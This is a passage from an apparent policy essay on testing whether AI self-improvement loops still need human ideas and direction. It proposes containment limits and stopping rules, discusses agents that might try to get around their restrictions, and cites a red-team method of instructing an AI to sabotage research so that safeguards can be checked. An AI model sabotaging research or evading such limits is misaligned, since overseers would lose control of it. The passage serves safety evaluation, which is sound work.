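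An accidental shortage can be better evidence of whether a laboratory depends on an input than a decision to stop buying it. A laboratory usually stops buying something when it has found a substitute, so steady progress afterwards doesn't show that it never needed the input. But a laboratory doesn't choose when a delivery of chips is late. If its half-yearly gain then falls from 15 points to nine, while the gain at similar laboratories with enough chips falls from 15 to 13, the shortage may have reduced its gain by about four points.

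Even that estimate could be wrong. The laboratory might keep running its most valuable experiments during a short delay, which would hide the effect of a permanent limit. It could also copy ideas that its rivals had tested on their own chips. Natural experiments are probably best for spotting large dependences and for deciding which inputs to test properly.

Public contests provide more regular comparisons. In an April note, METR (2026) describes the speedrun as useful for comparing agents' contributions with human progress over time. The speedrun's organisers could run one track where agents can use only human ideas published before a set date and another where they can also use newer ones, though the results would apply only to training small models.

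### The danger of a test that succeeds

Testing whether a self-improvement loop needs human direction means running it without any. If the loop keeps improving, the test will have produced a system that needs people only for approval, and that system may already be more capable than expected.

The argument for testing anyway is that laboratories are automating their research whether or not anyone runs such tests. Without a controlled test, they may discover that a self-improvement loop no longer needs people only when a leading model is already improving itself with the company's full supply of chips. Learning this from a small model in a closed environment would be much safer.

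However, the safest test may be the least informative. Weak models may depend on human ideas simply because they are weak, so their failure would not be reassuring about stronger ones. Making the models stronger makes the result more relevant and the test more dangerous. The best place to start is probably the arm without fresh data, because people keep full control of the research and the result would still be valuable. The arm without human choice should begin with models well below the current best, under strict limits:

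- The shared services enforce a fixed budget of chips, and the run ends after three generations.
- The arm has no internet access, and nobody uses its models for other work.
- The run stops if a generation gains more than an agreed number of points, or if an agent tries to get around its restrictions.

The laboratory should test its monitoring before it starts a loop that runs for months. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counting how often the usual safeguards catch the sabotage. If the safeguards miss sabotage that the system was told to commit, they are not adequate for the loop.

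The stopping rules also need exact numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the AI companies it discusses have not proposed levels at which their measures of automation would trigger limits. A laboratory that chooses a limit after seeing the results will be under pressure to choose one that lets it continue.

The laboratory should not be the only judge either, since METR doubted Anthropic's August conclusion that it was still below the company's own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. An outside assessor could write and keep the hidden tasks, watch the logs and have the authority to stop the run, which METR lacked when it assessed Anthropic.

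A withholding test might need fewer redactions than that assessment did. The public could learn a great deal from the share of its normal pace that each arm kept, without learning how any of the improvements worked. But publishing even that number could be dangerous, since rivals who read that a loop had kept 95% of its pace without human ideas might be encouraged to remove people from their own. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive measures of automation, and results like this would be a good reason to do so. The assessor could then send the full results to a government body immediately and publish less detail, or publish later.
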